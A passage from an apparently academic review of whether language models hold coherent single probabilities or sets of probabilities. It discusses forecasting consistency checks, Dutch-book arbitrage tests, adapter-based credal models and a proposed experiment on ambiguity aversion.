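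The substitution made the models' choices less consistent and changed their estimated attitudes to risk and loss, whereas it should have made little difference if each phrase worked like its number. Some of this change may come from the method, which rescales each pair of phrases so that their numbers add up to 1. If a model reads two phrases as 30 and 90 per cent, for example, the analysis treats them as 25 and 75. The estimates were also unreliable even with exact probabilities, since the theory fitted two of the seven models poorly and estimates of how much more losses matter than gains ranged from 0.01 to 4. The experiment is good evidence that wording matters, but it can't show whether a model treats "likely" as a range of probabilities.

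### Whether a model's forecasts fit one prior

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models logically related questions about future events, one question at a time. They treated the answers as a market-maker's prices and calculated how much profit an opponent could guarantee. If a model gives H a probability of p and not-H a probability of q, its score is

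−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when p and q add up to 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failure. The table covers four of their ten checks and shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each one.

| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| H and not-H add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
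| Two phrasings of a question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no more probable than its consequence | 27% | 18% |
| P(H) × P(G given H) equals P(H and G) | 41% | 66% |

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of all 14 events that these ranges can form. They then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167, which allowed a sure profit of 1.1 cents per dollar.

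The average sure profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A credal set could explain the smaller figure but probably not the larger one. Suppose an agent used Walley's model with s = 2 on the 60 returns and answered each question with an arbitrary number from its interval. The intervals would be 2/62, or about 0.03, wide, and a single probability function would lie inside all of them. Each answer would then be within about 0.03 of that function's value, so the sure profit could not exceed about 3 cents per dollar.

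Adding irrelevant details to the prompt raised the sure profit as much as tenfold, and adding a real news headline about the company raised it by less. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) explains why more training on text might not remove such effects of wording. Suppose half of all authors assert H and half deny it, and 60 per cent of those who assert it write formally, compared with 40 per cent of those who deny it. A model that predicts text perfectly will then give H a probability of 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it is informal. If the model trades at those probabilities, a trader could pay it 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if H is true, then sell the ticket back for 60 cents, making a sure profit of 20 cents.

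Models are more consistent when the questions concern a single event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested had excellent scores for consistency across the possible outcomes of one event. A model's answers can therefore fit one probability function when they concern a single event, but fail to fit one when someone asks about related events separately.

### Whether inconsistency falls as capability rises

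Models that forecast better are usually more consistent. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by coherence and by accuracy, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91. In Paleka and colleagues' data, inconsistency correlated with forecasting error at 0.62 for the market questions and 0.49 for the news questions.

Training a model on forecasts makes its probabilities more consistent on some checks but can make them less consistent on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding its forecasts. After training, the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against the model fell by 15 per cent overall, and by 67 per cent on the check that compares an event with its consequence. The guaranteed profit rose by 46 per cent on the check that the probabilities of H and not-H add up to 1.

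Correcting the answers afterwards has had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks itself related questions and adjusts its answers to make them consistent. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) finds that forecasting agents are still inconsistent, for example in their forecasts of whether a candidate will win by at least 1 per cent and by at least 5 per cent. Its method, which also examines the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts, improved both consistency and accuracy.

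Consistency is an incomplete measure of progress, because a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything, or is certain of everything, passes several of the checks. In tests of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that some of the largest model's apparent coherence came from near-total confidence. When that model was unsure of a fact, a trader could still make up to 15 cents per dollar by asking it about a claim and its negation, or by changing the question's format.

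The evidence supports a limited version of the prediction that capable agents develop sharp credences. Better forecasters give answers that come closer to fitting a single probability function, at least on questions that resemble those in the tests. But the large models that Bini and colleagues tested always chose the known urn, even though they were good at probability. So a system can make coherent forecasts and still make ambiguity-averse choices.

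### An AI built to have a credal set

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, build imprecision into a language model. They train several adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust a fixed model, using different settings and different samples of the same data. Each adapter gives every possible answer a probability. The system rules out an answer if some other answer's lowest probability across the adapters is higher than that answer's highest, a rule called interval dominance. It commits to an answer only if all the others are ruled out. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that remain.

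Suppose one adapter gives answer X a probability of 0.40 and answer Y 0.20, while another gives X 0.55 and Y 0.45. The system doesn't commit to an answer, because X's lowest probability (0.40) is less than Y's highest (0.45). Under maximality it would choose X, since both adapters give X a higher probability than Y. Interval dominance is therefore the more cautious rule, but it is easier to apply because it uses only the lowest and highest probability of each answer.

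Manchingal and colleagues tested the system with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, it committed to one answer 73–91 per cent of the time, and 89–98 per cent of those answers were correct. Corrupting the text that accompanied the questions lowered the commitment rate from 87–92 per cent to 65–71 per cent. On open-ended questions, the system was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than other methods that answered the same share of questions.

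These results show that keeping a set of probability distributions can be useful, but not that training leads to imprecise beliefs. Each adapter is an ordinary model with one distribution, and the set exists because the designers keep all the adapters instead of averaging them. The range of probabilities also depends on how many adapters they train, since adding one can widen the range but never narrow it. Because all the adapters share the same underlying model, they may all make the same mistake, and the system will then commit to it.

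### A test that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would combine repeated sampling, mild sweetening (slightly improving an offer) and paired bets. The experimenter would offer the model a ticket that pays $20 if H is true, where H is an invented event about which the model has little evidence. The offer would be made in many wordings, with a fresh session each time. For each wording, the experimenter would look for a price near which the model switches from buying to refusing, then do the same for a $20 ticket on a fair coin. About 390 answers per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in purchases from 50 to 60 per cent.

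The experimenter then takes $1 off the price. In other sessions, the model chooses between two identical tickets on H, one costing $1 more. Finally, the experimenter offers Elga's bets A and B in separate sessions. The table shows what to expect from different agents, assuming the imprecise ones have credences in H from 0.1 to 0.8.

| Explanation | $1 off the ticket on H | Two identical tickets at different prices | Bets A and B, each alone |
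|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp credence with random errors | Buys slightly more often, as with the coin ticket | Sometimes takes the dearer one | Accepts at least one most of the time |
| Sharp credence that shifts with wording | Buys almost every time | Takes the cheaper one | Accepts at least one under any given wording |
| Credal set with maximality | No reliable change, though $1 off the coin ticket works | Takes the cheaper one | May refuse both |
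| Credal set with maximin expected utility | Buys almost every time | Takes the cheaper one | Refuses both |
| Learned habit of avoiding unknown odds | May still refuse | Takes the cheaper one | Refuses both in familiar settings |

Random errors and maximality can both make a model insensitive to a $1 discount on H. The choice between identical tickets distinguishes them, because a model that often makes errors over small sums will also sometimes pay $1 too much for the same ticket. The paired bets are needed to detect maximin, because an agent that follows it looks as if it has sharp credences in the sweetening test.

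A model might also refuse both bets because it dislikes any risk of losing money. The experimenter can check this by offering the same bets on a fair coin, where each has an expected gain of $2.50. The experimenter can also offer A and B as a package to see whether the model recognises a sure gain of $5. A model that refuses each bet alone but accepts the package behaves like the maximin agent.

An experimenter can test for a learned habit by varying the information a model receives about other people's choices. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a suitable design for coin-toss lotteries. Some models were given text saying that about 60 per cent of people accepted a particular lottery, and others were given text saying that nearly everyone did. In a version with urns, some models would be given text saying that most people preferred the unknown urn. If the model's choices followed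 the reported majority, imitation would be the better explanation, since other people's preferences are not evidence about which balls are in the urn.

The experimenter could also show the model a growing number of draws from the unknown urn. If the model's caution came from a credal set that is updated as Walley's is, it should fade as the draws accumulate, while a habit triggered by the word "unknown" should persist. A habit that faded with evidence, did not depend on the reported majority and appeared in unfamiliar settings would produce the same choices as maximin expected utility throughout the experiment.
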